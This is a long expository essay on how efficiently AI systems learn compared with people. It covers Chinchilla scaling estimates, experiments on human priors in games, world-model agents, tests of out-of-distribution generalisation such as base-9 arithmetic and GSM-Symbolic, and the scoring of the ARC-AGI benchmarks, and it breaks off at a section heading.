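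Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and fitted their results with

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the loss, the average penalty for the probabilities a model gives to the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited N and D, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A/N^α is the extra loss from limited model size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data. The fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. People often call this the Chinchilla formula, after a model the team trained according to it.

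Suppose a developer has a fixed amount of computation, C ≈ 6ND, and chooses N and D to minimize the loss. The saving from unlimited parameters then follows in three steps. The first is a standard derivation, which *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) sets out.

1. Replace D with C/6N in the formula and set the derivative with respect to N to zero. This gives α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β. At the best choice, then, the size term is β/α times the data term, or 0.82 times.
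2. Now let N grow without limit. The size term vanishes, and the data term can rise to fill its place without changing the loss. If D′ is the new, smaller number of tokens, then B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) · B/D^β.
3. Solve for the saving: D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β) = 1.82^3.57, which is about 8.5.

So an infinitely large model would need 8.5 times less data than a compute-optimal one to reach the same loss. Patel rounds this to 10. Going from 5 trillion parameters to the brain's 100 trillion would only cut the required data to about a quarter.

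The published constants are not quite right, but correcting them hardly changes the saving. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 240 training runs from one of the original graphs and found that the constants fitted them badly. The DeepMind team's fitting procedure had stopped too early, and rounding had added to the error. With the corrected exponents, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, the saving falls to 7.1. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to other data with both exponents equal to 0.353, which also gives 7.1.

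A more serious difficulty is that the figure holds only for a compute-optimal starting point. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers deliberately train many small models on far more data than that, because small models are cheap to run. For such a model the size term is much larger than the data term, so more parameters would save much more data. With the corrected constants, unlimited parameters would cut the data needed by a model of 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens by a factor of about 170, to 90 billion tokens. This larger saving does not rescue the objection, because the infinitely large model would still need some 350 times as much data as a person's 200 million words, or about 260 million tokens.

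The corrected formula also predicts that a model with unlimited parameters, trained on 260 million tokens, would have a loss of 3.56, compared with 1.97 for Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. This means the unlimited model would give the true next token a probability of roughly 3%, compared with 14% for Chinchilla. The exact prediction deserves little trust, because the original training runs used 5 to 500 billion tokens, far more than 260 million, and *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula predicts worse the further it has to extrapolate. The formula also describes only one family of networks, trained in one way, so it need not apply to a brain. Patel concludes that people must be "on a different scaling curve altogether". Still, the calculation makes it fairly safe to say that developers could not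 match human sample efficiency just by making present models larger.

### Video games without the familiar cues

People bring inborn knowledge and early experience to a new task as priors. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much priors help. They built a simple game in which a character climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, fetches a key and opens a door. They then redrew it in versions that made various things unrecognisable but kept the layout and the shortest route the same. For each version they recruited 120 people, told them nothing about the goal and timed them.

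| Version of the game | Average time to finish, in minutes |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 |
| Objects appear as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 |
| Dangers look like treats, and the key and door like dangers | 6.1 |
| No two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 |
| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 |
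| All cues about objects removed together | 20 |

In the last version people died 40 times on average, instead of about 3, and moved around almost at random. Many said they could finish only by memorising the game. Those 20 minutes may be an underestimate, because many players gave up, and Dubey and colleagues had to raise the pay to keep the others going.

They also tested a reinforcement learning agent on a smaller, similar game, since the full one was too hard for it. People finished the small game in about 3,000 key presses and the agent in about 4 million. Removing most of the cues made no difference to the agent, which had never learned what a ladder or a key was. It took longer only when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike, probably because its type of network is built to treat similar-looking things in similar ways.

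These results show that priors explain much of people's speed, but a good deal of it remains unexplained. Removing every cue about objects made people about 11 times slower. At the pace of the smaller game, 20 minutes is around 60,000 key presses, and the agent needed over 60 times as many on an easier game. Priors that the experiment left in place must explain some of the remaining gap, such as the expectation that things fall down and that the left arrow key moves the character left. Dubey and colleagues had played their game hundreds of times, yet they found it extremely hard to finish a version that removed those too. Nobody has found a way to remove all of a person's priors, so such experiments cannot show how well people learn apart from them.

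Priors can also hurt performance. In another game, a robot could walk straight to a princess, but rewards were hidden elsewhere on the screen. Thirty people assumed the princess was the goal and went to her at once, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

If priors matter this much, then a machine with the right ones should learn about as fast as people do. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes such a machine, called EMPA, and compares it with 300 people on 90 simple video games. EMPA starts with the assumption that a world contains objects and agents, that these belong to kinds, and that contact between two kinds has a definite effect. It represents possible rules for the game as short programs, keeps those that best explain what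 it has observed, and plans by simulating the game under its best guess at the rules. It also seeks out contact between kinds of object that it hasn't yet seen touch, because these events reveal the most about the rules.

Tsividis and colleagues scored each learner by multiplying the share of levels it completed by the number of levels it completed per step. EMPA scored within a factor of ten of people on 79 of the 90 games. DDQN, a standard deep reinforcement learning program without such ideas, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In one game, the player must find a key and reach an exit while dodging monsters. People and EMPA won every level of it within 500 steps, while DDQN took 100,000 steps to win four levels and had not won the fifth after a million steps.

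EMPA can learn so fast because it has relatively little left to find out. With ten kinds of object, its language can describe at least 3.6 × 10^37 games. If all are equally likely, picking one takes only about 125 bits of information, which a few hundred well-chosen moves can easily supply. A network that starts with random weights has no such restricted set of games to choose from.

EMPA's priors would take up very little room in a genome, yet they seem to cut the data needed to learn these games by a factor of a thousand or more, so we can't use the size of the genome to determine how much people inherit. But EMPA's scores are weaker evidence of general intelligence than they seem, because its language for rules is part of the language the games were written in, and it receives a list of objects and positions instead of a picture. In Chollet's terms, the developers supplied most of the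 solution. Children somehow get comparable priors for the real world, which has no such description language.

### Practising in imagination

Model-based reinforcement learning is another way to make up for a shortage of data. The agent learns a world model, a network that predicts the result of each action, and then practises inside that model. An hour of real experience can support many hours of simulated practice.

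EfficientZero V2 learns to play Atari games by predicting the next state of the game and the reward for a move, searching through imagined moves for a good one, and training itself to pick such moves directly. It also re-evaluates its earlier play using its latest predictions. Wang and colleagues gave it 100,000 decisions in each of 26 games, or about two hours of play per game. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1, its median score was 1.29 and its mean was 2.43. The network started untrained, so deep learning does not always need vastly more experience than people do.

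The results vary enormously from game to game, however. EfficientZero V2 beat the human score in 15 of the 26 games. A few games raise its mean a lot, such as Breakout, where it did nearly 14 times as well as the human player. In Freeway it scored zero. In Private Eye it scored about 100 points, while the human player scored about 70,000. Private Eye gives few rewards, and only after a long search, but a player who knows what a detective does has some idea of where to look. Imagined practice is less useful for finding a first reward than for exploiting rewards the agent has already found.

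Minecraft is a harder test because its landscapes are large and differ from game to game. To find a diamond, players have to gather wood, make a series of tools and dig deep, which takes experienced people about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The system in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) learned to do this from scratch, with up to 100 million steps of live play. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap then built Dreamer 4 (*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, 2025), which trained without playing the actual game. It learned a world model from 2,541 hours of recorded human play and practised only inside that model.

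Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe, the tool needed to mine diamonds, in 29% of its hour-long test games and found a diamond in 0.7%. An earlier OpenAI agent, which had learned to imitate players from 270,000 hours of video, rarely got beyond making sticks. Dreamer 4 therefore did better with a hundredth of the data. It still looks much weaker than experienced players, who find diamonds routinely, even though it trained on more than a hundred days of continuous recorded play.

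Another result from the same work may matter more for the comparison with people. Most video shows what happened but doesn't record the actions people took. Hafner and colleagues gave the world model all the video but recorded actions for only 100 hours of it. Its predictions of what an action would do were 85% as good as with all the actions on one measure of image quality, and equally good on another. It could also predict the effects of actions in two regions of the game for which it had video but no recorded actions. A child who watches others for years before trying something could be learning in a similar way. If so, hours of practice would be a poor measure of the data behind the skill.

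Researchers can also give a language model useful priors by first training it on data that contains no language. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) generated sequences of patterns on a grid of 144 cells, in which each cell changes according to its neighbours. Every sequence followed its own random rule, so a model had to infer the rule from earlier patterns to predict the next one. They trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on 164 million tokens of these patterns and then on ordinary text. These models reached the same loss on text up to 1.6 times faster than models trained on text alone. Their final perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, was up to 6% lower at the largest size. Training on the patterns first also helped more than training first on 1.6 billion tokens of high-quality text.

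Most of the benefit was in the attention layers, the parts of the network that relate tokens to one another. This fits the idea that the model was learning to infer a rule from context, which is useful whatever the text is about. The effect on reasoning was small. On a set of school mathematics problems, the share that a model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%.

### Does the gap dissolve?

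Some researchers conclude from results like these that most of the gap disappears once the comparison is fair. People bring years of experience and evolved priors to a task, their brains are larger than the models, and they probably use world models. Developers have also had little reason to use less text while it was cheap. These researchers think the missing pieces are mostly known, and that adding them would require more computation but no major discovery.

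For small games this seems about right, since both EMPA and EfficientZero V2 learn many of them at roughly human speed. For language, the known savings are much smaller than the gap between models and people. Unlimited parameters would reduce the data needed by a factor of 7 or 8 compared with a compute-optimal model. Repeating text up to four times works almost as well as using the same amount of fresh text. Cellular automata reduce the data needed by a factor of 1.6. If these savings multiplied, which nobody has shown, they would come to a factor of about 50, while the gap in training totals is a factor of at least 10,000. The rest would have to come from priors, the senses, the greater range of things a model learns, or a better way of learning, and no experiment has measured how much each contributes.

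Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how brain-like AI might work, agrees that it is unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours at the wheel with a self-driving car's whole training. He proposes matching the data instead. A general learning algorithm known today would spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then get 30 hours in real cars with minimal instruction. He argues that no known algorithm would then drive to a human standard, because if one did, somebody would already have used it in place of the far more laborious methods of Waymo and Tesla.

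A defender of the other view answered that a car's neural network has to run on the car's own computer, which in a Tesla has 16 gigabytes of memory. He thought it about 60% likely that something like EfficientZero V2, scaled up far beyond what any current car could run, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Two years is several hundred times the teenager's practice but much less than the teenager's life, so either side could cite such a result as support. He agreed that a few ideas are still missing, especially on how to train a world model that transfers to new situations.

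Byrnes's test is a better way to pose the question because it fixes both the total experience and the amount of practice at the new skill. It is reasonable for him to draw an inference from the fact that nobody has done it, given how much money the car companies would have saved, but a failed attempt would be stronger evidence. He also objects to counting only real experience. If a program needed 100 real games of chess and 40 million simulated ones, he would still want to know about the 40 million, because they are part of how it learns. That is fair if the aim is to understand how brains and machines differ, but only the real attempts matter for a robot that breaks something every time it fails.

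Both sides accept that priors explain a large part of why people learn quickly, and that current systems lack something. They disagree about whether the missing part is a new principle or a combination of known ones, and nobody can settle that until someone builds a system that has it.

### Who pays for inefficient training

Patel takes the gap more seriously than most, but he doubts that it matters much to the business of AI. He imagines a person with a learning disability who has to read every public program on GitHub, the code-sharing website, before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would pay to train this person, because they would be near retirement by the time they finished and could then work on only one project at a time. A model with the same disability is a good investment, because a company can train it quickly on many computers and spread the cost over billions of sessions.

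Suppose training a model in some skill costs $100 million. That adds 10 cents to each use if customers use the skill a billion times, but $100,000 if they use it only a thousand times. Inefficient training is therefore affordable for common tasks, and Patel thinks much office work consists of such tasks. The growing revenue of AI companies supports his view so far. Rare tasks, and tasks nobody could have foreseen, remain expensive or impossible to train for.

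He says that how much of a job consists of such tasks depends on the job, not on AI. Some jobs were so predictable that simpler machines took over much of the work long ago. In other jobs, people face problems every day that are very different from anything in the training data. He counts software engineering as one of these, and in June 2026 he was willing to bet that demand for human software engineers would be higher in 2028 than it was then. He writes that AI companies' plan for such jobs is to automate AI research first and leave the problem of sample efficiency to the automated researchers.

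## What counts as out of distribution for a model trained on the web

Patel's claim that software engineers regularly face problems very different from anything in the training data is only as clear as the word "different". Statisticians have an exact definition, though it is hard to apply to a model trained on the web. Suppose a learner receives inputs x and has to give answers y. The examples it learns from have a joint probability distribution, which always splits into two factors:

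P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x).

A distribution shift is a difference between training and test in P(x), P(y | x), or both. P(x) is how often each input x occurs, and P(y | x) is the probability of each answer y given that input.

If a child has learned to add two-digit numbers, a page of five-digit sums changes P(x), because the sums are new, but addition works as before. A teacher can instead change P(y | x) by announcing that all numbers are now in base 9, where nine is written as 10. The child can then get the same two-digit sums as before, but the answer to 25 + 36 is now 62 instead of 61.

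For a language model the distinction is less clear, because the input is the whole prompt. "25 + 36 in base 9" is a different input from "25 + 36", and its correct answer has always been 62, so a new rule stated in the prompt formally changes only P(x). *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) avoids this difficulty by splitting the prompt into a problem, x, and the conditions for solving it, w, such as the number base. The task is then a function f_w(x), and an experimenter can keep the kind of problem the same and change only w.

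### Why the definition is hard to apply

Applying the definition requires knowing P(x) in training, and for most leading models only the developer has the data. Even the developer could not easily tell whether the data includes a given task. A collection of 33 trillion tokens, the amount DeepSeek used, almost certainly includes some lessons on number bases, so base-9 addition is rare in it but not absent. Wu and colleagues admit that they cannot know how often their altered conditions appeared in the models' training data. For such a model, being out of distribution is a matter of degree, which outsiders cannot measure directly.

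Contamination, the presence of test items or close variants of them in the training data, is hard to rule out. A developer can search for exact copies of a test question, but the search will miss translations, paraphrases, and worked answers to the same question with different numbers. Synthetic text can also introduce contamination, because a model trained on test items may generate very similar text that ends up in the next model's training data.

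Geometry seems to offer a way to define novelty without these judgements. Each example becomes a point, with one coordinate for each measurement, such as the brightness of a pixel. The convex hull of the training points is the set of all their weighted averages. For three points on a sheet of paper, the hull is the triangle they form. A new point inside the hull counts as interpolation, and one outside it counts as extrapolation. People often say that neural networks work well only because they interpolate.

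Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that in this sense networks hardly ever interpolate. They cite a theorem about points drawn evenly from a ball in d dimensions. When d is large, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull only if there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d training points. That is roughly 11 trillion points for 100 dimensions and 6 × 10^27 for 200. A photograph in ImageNet, a standard image dataset, has 150,528 coordinates. New points tend to fall outside the hull because in many dimensions nearly all of a body's volume lies close to its surface, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) also explains. The outermost twentieth of a ball's radius contains 14% of the volume in three dimensions and 99.4% in a hundred.

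The same thing happens with real images. Balestriero and colleagues randomly picked some of the 512 numbers that a trained network uses to represent an image. With 10 numbers, about 90% of ImageNet's test images fell inside the hull of a million training images, but with 30, about 1% did.

Networks do extrapolate, in the sense that they handle inputs outside the convex hull of their training data, but so does the simplest classifier. A new photograph of a cat, taken with the same camera as the training photographs, is almost certain to lie outside the hull, and networks classify it easily. Knowing whether an input lies outside the hull therefore doesn't help predict whether a model will get it wrong.

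### Four kinds of novelty

A more useful question is what is new about a problem. Sometimes only surface details such as the names, numbers or wording are new, and the steps of the solution stay the same. A problem can also combine familiar parts in a new way, as when a word problem about the price of a phone call gains a second price change and a discount. It can also change a rule in a familiar procedure, as in addition in base 9 or chess with the knights and bishops swapped. Finally, a problem may need a new concept. Kepler could predict a planet's position from the shape of its orbit, but explaining the orbit took Newton's idea of a gravitational force.

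Tests that change only surface details, such as names, can expose narrow competence, because a system that fails them has probably memorised something. Passing them is weak evidence of generality, because a system with a separate skill for every type of school problem would also pass. Passing tests that combine known parts in new ways is somewhat better evidence, but developers can generate almost unlimited practice problems of this kind.

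A test of generality needs new rules or new concepts. New rules should also conflict with the patterns the model learned in training, or an old skill may be enough. If the prompt gives only examples, the model has to work out the rule as well as apply it. New concepts would provide the best evidence, but they are very hard to test because anyone who can grade the answers already has the concept and has often published it.

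### Substitutes for knowing the training data

When evaluators cannot inspect a model's training data, one option is to test the model on material that appeared after that data ended. This rules out exact copies but not similar items, since a new exam usually resembles earlier ones. The new items may also be harder than the old ones, so a lower score on them does not necessarily mean that the old items were in the training data.

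Both problems affect a much-discussed pair of scores from 2026. OpenAI, which developed GPT-6 Astra, reported that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, and 39% on a version without historical material. The company built the second version from cases from June to August 2026, and says elsewhere that it did so "due to contamination concerns". Its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5% on the first version to 5.5% on the second, or to 11.5% when it ran into fewer of the test's limits.

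The drop of 61 percentage points does not measure contamination. The new version has only 20 items, which alone gives a standard error of up to 11 points. OpenAI also warns that some of the items may be impossible under the test's conditions, so the highest achievable score is unknown, and nobody has shown that the items are otherwise as hard as the old ones. We can still conclude that 100% overstates how well Astra would do on fresh cases. Astra also scored more than three times as high as its predecessor on the new version, so its advantage is unlikely to come mainly from remembering old material. But even a perfect score on fresh cases of a familiar kind would reveal little about general intelligence, because such cases are mostly new in their details and combinations.

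Another substitute is to alter a familiar task and compare scores on the two versions, but the altered version may be harder in itself or may also be common on the web. Evaluators can also build tasks that are meant to be new. However, the writers draw on the same culture that produced the training data, and once the tasks are public, as with the ARC puzzles, developers can prepare their models for them. Researchers who want to be certain of what a model has seen can train a small one on data they made themselves, but their findings may not hold for a large model.

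### Arithmetic in base 9

Wu and colleagues altered 11 tasks on which language models did well, including logic, programming, chess and chords on a retuned guitar. In the simplest, they gave each model 1,000 two-digit additions in each of several bases. They asked for answers with and without an instruction to think step by step. They also checked that the model knew what the base was, by asking for the number that comes after a given one. GPT-4, the strongest model they tested, got these percentages right:

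| Base | Addition, answer only | Addition, step by step | Next number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3 | 60.2 | 98.0 |
| 9 | 23.4 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 100.0 |
| 11 | 38.4 | 56.5 | 91.0 |
| 16 | 63.0 | 74.0 | 100.0 |

GPT-4 could usually count in base 9 but mostly failed to add in it. Wu and colleagues concede that base 9 may be slightly harder than base 10, because its sums have more digits on average. This cannot explain much of the gap, since GPT-4 did far better in base 8, where sums are even longer. Bases 8 and 16 are common in computing, while 9 and 11 are rarely used despite being closer to ten. GPT-4 therefore did better in the bases it had probably seen more text about, as one would expect if it had learned each base more or less separately.

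Programming showed a similar gap. The programming language Python numbers list items from 0. Wu and colleagues made up a version that starts from 1 and chose 53 problems where this changes the answer. GPT-4's success rate on them fell from 82.5% in ordinary Python to 40.5% in the made-up version.

But GPT-4 was doing more than reciting. When the prompt included 16 worked examples, its step-by-step score in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 88.4%. A gap remained, as Wu and colleagues stress, but 16 examples are very few for such a large improvement. They conclude that a model can both reason and recite. In most of their tasks, the models that did better on the ordinary version also did better on the altered one.

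Since GPT-4 came out in 2023, developers have trained models by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, but this has not removed the problem in small models. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), two models trained this way, with 7 billion and 3 billion parameters, got 74.8% and 64.2% of ordinary problems right. Their scores fell to 41.2% and 36.0% when the problems set rules that contradict common knowledge, and in their written reasoning the models often fell back on what they had memorised. *MatheMagic* (2025) changed the rules of arithmetic and gave language models examples from which to work out the new ones. Qwen2.5 32B, one of the larger models, began to adapt as the number of examples grew, but it still gave the ordinary arithmetic answer more often than chance would explain.

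*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) reports newer results for small reasoning models, which solved every addition problem in base 10. On multiplication in base 7, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 failed on 6% of problems at size 3 and 74% at size 4. The model could evidently multiply in base 7 at size 3, so its failures at size 4 look more like slips in a long calculation than ignorance of the rule.

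These small models are poor evidence about the frontier models of late 2026, which have matched people on ARC-AGI-3. Falling back on familiar patterns may be mostly a weakness of small or early models. Repeating the experiment with a current model and a rarely used number base would test this directly.

### Word problems with new numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested the mildest kind of novelty using GSM8K, a popular collection of school math word problems whose questions and answers are public. They turned 100 of the problems into templates, generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers, and gave them to 25 models. Most models did worse on the new versions than on the originals, although the drop for GPT-4o was negligible. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names, and adding clauses that required extra solution steps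 lowered them further.

The best-known result came from adding an irrelevant clause to a problem. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. Five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, subtracted the five small kiwis and got 185. Such clauses reduced scores by up to 65%, and scores did not generally recover when the prompt included eight worked versions of the same question. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as a sign that language models cannot reason logically and instead imitate steps from their training data.

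Mirzadeh and colleagues' evidence on new names and numbers is weaker than it looked. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated that part of the study with 20 of the original models, using a statistical method that accounts for differences in question difficulty. Only eight models showed a significant change. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported, and accounting for this removed the effect in half of the remaining cases. For five of the eight models, the effect was not significant with any of four other prompt wordings.

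With only 100 original questions, a test can easily miss a drop of a few points, so a non-significant result does not prove that there was no drop. Most of the 25 models did worse on the new versions, but this is weaker evidence of a drop than it seems, because all of them answered the same 100 originals. If those happened to have easy numbers, every model would have scored higher on them.

Długosz and colleagues tested old models and did not examine the irrelevant clauses. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) tested newer models on the same 100 problems. The stronger ones mostly coped with changes of format and wording, and only GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, collapsed when the problems contained distracting material. The claim that language models cannot ignore an irrelevant sentence was fair for many models in 2024 but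 is not true of the stronger ones now. Their improvement is weak evidence of generality, because developers have had two years to train on such problems.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

New concepts are easiest to study when researchers make all the training data themselves. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around suns, totaling 20 billion tokens, and trained a 109-million-parameter network to predict the next position. Its predictions on unseen solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

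Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. To test whether the network had learned anything like this, Vafa and colleagues trained it further on examples of the force, then used a program to search for a short formula that fit its answers. The program found a different wrong formula for each of five sets of solar systems, and in three of these formulas the force did not depend on distance. The examples contained enough information to find the correct law, because a very simple method led to it on all five sets when given the true masses, positions and velocities instead of the network's own representation.

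The network could thus predict orbits extremely well using something that was useless for calculating forces. Vafa and colleagues describe it as a collection of rules of thumb, each suited to one task. This is close to what broad but narrow competence would look like on a small scale.

They found a milder version of the same thing in the board game Othello. After training on 20 million games, a network almost always picked legal moves. When they trained it further to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board on which exactly the same moves were legal as on the real one. The earlier training still helped with a new task, raising one network's accuracy at identifying which colour had more pieces from 75.4% to 95.6%.

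Vafa and colleagues also tested three reasoning models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). They gave each model a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, without saying that the ten numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates of the force at the other moments were poor. All three could certainly have stated Newton's law if asked, so they failed because they did not recognise that it applied. But the test covered only five solar systems, and nobody has reported repeating it with the models of late 2026.

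In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the orbit network failed because of how Vafa and colleagues set it up. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an unrelated code, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead and added noise in training so that small errors would not build up. Given the last 100 positions, their network represented the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9), which resembles Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses. Given only the last two positions, it represented the force almost perfectly (about 0.999).

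So a network of this general type can form something like the concept of force, but Liu and colleagues gave it a lot of help. They let it see only two past positions because they knew that, in Newton's equations, the next position depends only on the last two. In Chollet's terms, they supplied a prior. They also kept the sun's mass the same, so the force depended on position alone. And they looked for force inside the network, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network used it when learning a new task, which is a harder requirement and closer to what people mean by understanding. The network that could see 100 positions made better long-range predictions than the Newtonian one, so training for prediction alone did not favor Newton's account.

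### People also do worse on unfamiliar versions

People also find unfamiliar versions of a task harder, which is an objection to all these tests. Few accountants could add quickly in base 9, but nobody concludes that they cannot add. Wu and colleagues plausibly reply that people may do worse under time pressure but can succeed if they have time to think and check their work. Mirzadeh and colleagues write that the results of a schoolchild who understood mathematics would not vary so much when only the names change, but neither group tested people.

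Human data from Dubey and colleagues partly support the objection. When they redrew a video game without its familiar cues, players took 11 times as long. A better reading is that the players relied on priors that no longer held, and those who kept going still learned the new version. Under the standard that some critics apply to language models, the same result would show that people don't really know how to play video games.

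Both general and narrow learners will score lower at first under new rules, so that drop cannot distinguish them. How quickly they recover is more informative. GPT-4 needed 16 worked examples to do well in base 9, and a person might need fewer or more. To find out, researchers would have to give people and models the same new rules and count the examples or moves each needs, roughly as ARC-AGI-3 does with unfamiliar games.

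## The ARC-AGI tests and what their fall shows

The ARC-AGI series began with Chollet's puzzles of 2019 and now has three versions. In each, the solver must work out a rule it should not have seen before from coloured grids and very little evidence. AI developers took about five years to reach high scores on version 1, little more than a year on version 2 and about five months on version 3. How much these scores count as evidence of generality depends on what the tests require and on the conditions of each run, which varied widely.

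### Grids with a few examples

A puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 consists of a few pairs of grids, each showing a picture before and after some change. The solver has to work out the change and apply it to one more grid. The grids have up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. One pair from an easy puzzle of this kind might look like this, where G is green, Y is yellow and a dot is an empty cell:

```
Before            After
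. G G G .         . G G G .
. G . G .         . G Y G .
. G G G .         . G G G .
. . . . .         . . . . .
. G G G .         . G G G .
. G . . .         . G . . .
. G G G .         . G G G .
```

The rule is to fill any space that green completely encloses. The lower shape is open on the right, which rules out simply filling every gap. Solving the puzzle takes no schooling, only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that a closed outline has an inside. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on its third test, explains that memorised answers are useless because each puzzle has its own rule, and that the examples are too few for ordinary statistical learning.

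ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025. Its puzzles keep the format of version 1 but combine several rules or use shapes as symbols. For example, a small key in one corner might pair a one-holed shape with red and a two-holed shape with blue. The solver would have to recognise the key, count the holes in the large shapes elsewhere and colour them to match. People need about 30 seconds for a version 1 puzzle and about 300 for a version 2 puzzle. The foundation's human score of 100% means only that at least one person solved each puzzle. The average person gets 76% right on version 1 and 60% on version 2, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026).

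*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that each of these puzzles has a single correct answer, which follows from the simplest rule that fits the examples. The solver also has all the evidence from the start and never has to look for more. This is a fair criticism of the first two versions of ARC-AGI.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 small games on a 64-by-64 grid. Players have at most five keys, an undo key and the ability to click on a cell. They know which controls are available, but nobody tells them what the controls do or how to win. Nothing moves until the player acts, so reflexes don't matter.

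*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the games, g50t. The player can rewind, which creates a ghost that repeats the path the player has just taken. To finish a level, the player has to plan these paths so that ghosts hold switches open at the right moments. The player has to discover the ghosts, the switches and the goal by experimenting.

The designers kept out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also wanted each game to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set. To compare two of their own games, they asked whether one program could solve both and be less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too similar. This test is a rough practical version of the program lengths in Chollet's formula.

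Only 25 of the games are public. The foundation uses another 55, called semi-private, to test commercial models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaks. The last 55 are for its contest. The hidden games are harder than the public ones, and the designers deliberately gave them different mechanics.

### Counting moves against people

ARC-AGI-3 scores action efficiency, so only moves count. Thinking, taking notes and running code cost nothing. If people need h moves for a level and the agent needs a, the agent's score for that level is

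min[ (h/a)², 1.15 ].

An agent that takes 20 moves where people take 10 gets 25%. ARC Prize stops any agent that takes more than five times as many moves as the median person, at which point the level would be worth only 4%. (*ARC-AGI-3* prints the formula with the cap inside the square, which would allow 132%, but gives 115% as the maximum in its text.)

Later levels count for more, because finishing them usually requires understanding the game. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. Suppose an agent matches people on the first three levels of a six-level game, takes twice as many moves on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. It scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 21, or 33%. A game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so using very few moves on the early levels doesn't make up for missing the late ones.

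The foundation measured the human baseline at a testing centre in San Francisco, where about ten members of the public tried each game. Its paper reports 486 participants and 2,893 attempts, including attempts at games it later dropped, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants. Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished, and had one attempt at each game. The foundation included a game in the test only if at least two people finished it.

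At first, the baseline for a level was the second-best player's number of moves. This made luck too important, since in at least one level an early guess could put the shortest solution out of reach. The cap was also 100%, so a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still scored below 100%. ARC Prize therefore changed the baseline to the median player's number of moves and raised the cap to 115%. Together, these changes added only about half a percentage point to scores.

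The median covers only people who completed the level, so the baseline is well above what an average participant achieved. In the published data for the 25 public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) succeeded. In one game, g50t, only 3 of 14 did. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average participant would have scored 48% on these games. That may understate what people can do, because unsuccessful attempts lasted a median of only 5.9 minutes, although participants had at least 20 minutes. Many apparently gave up and moved on to the next game.

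### From below 1% to 100%

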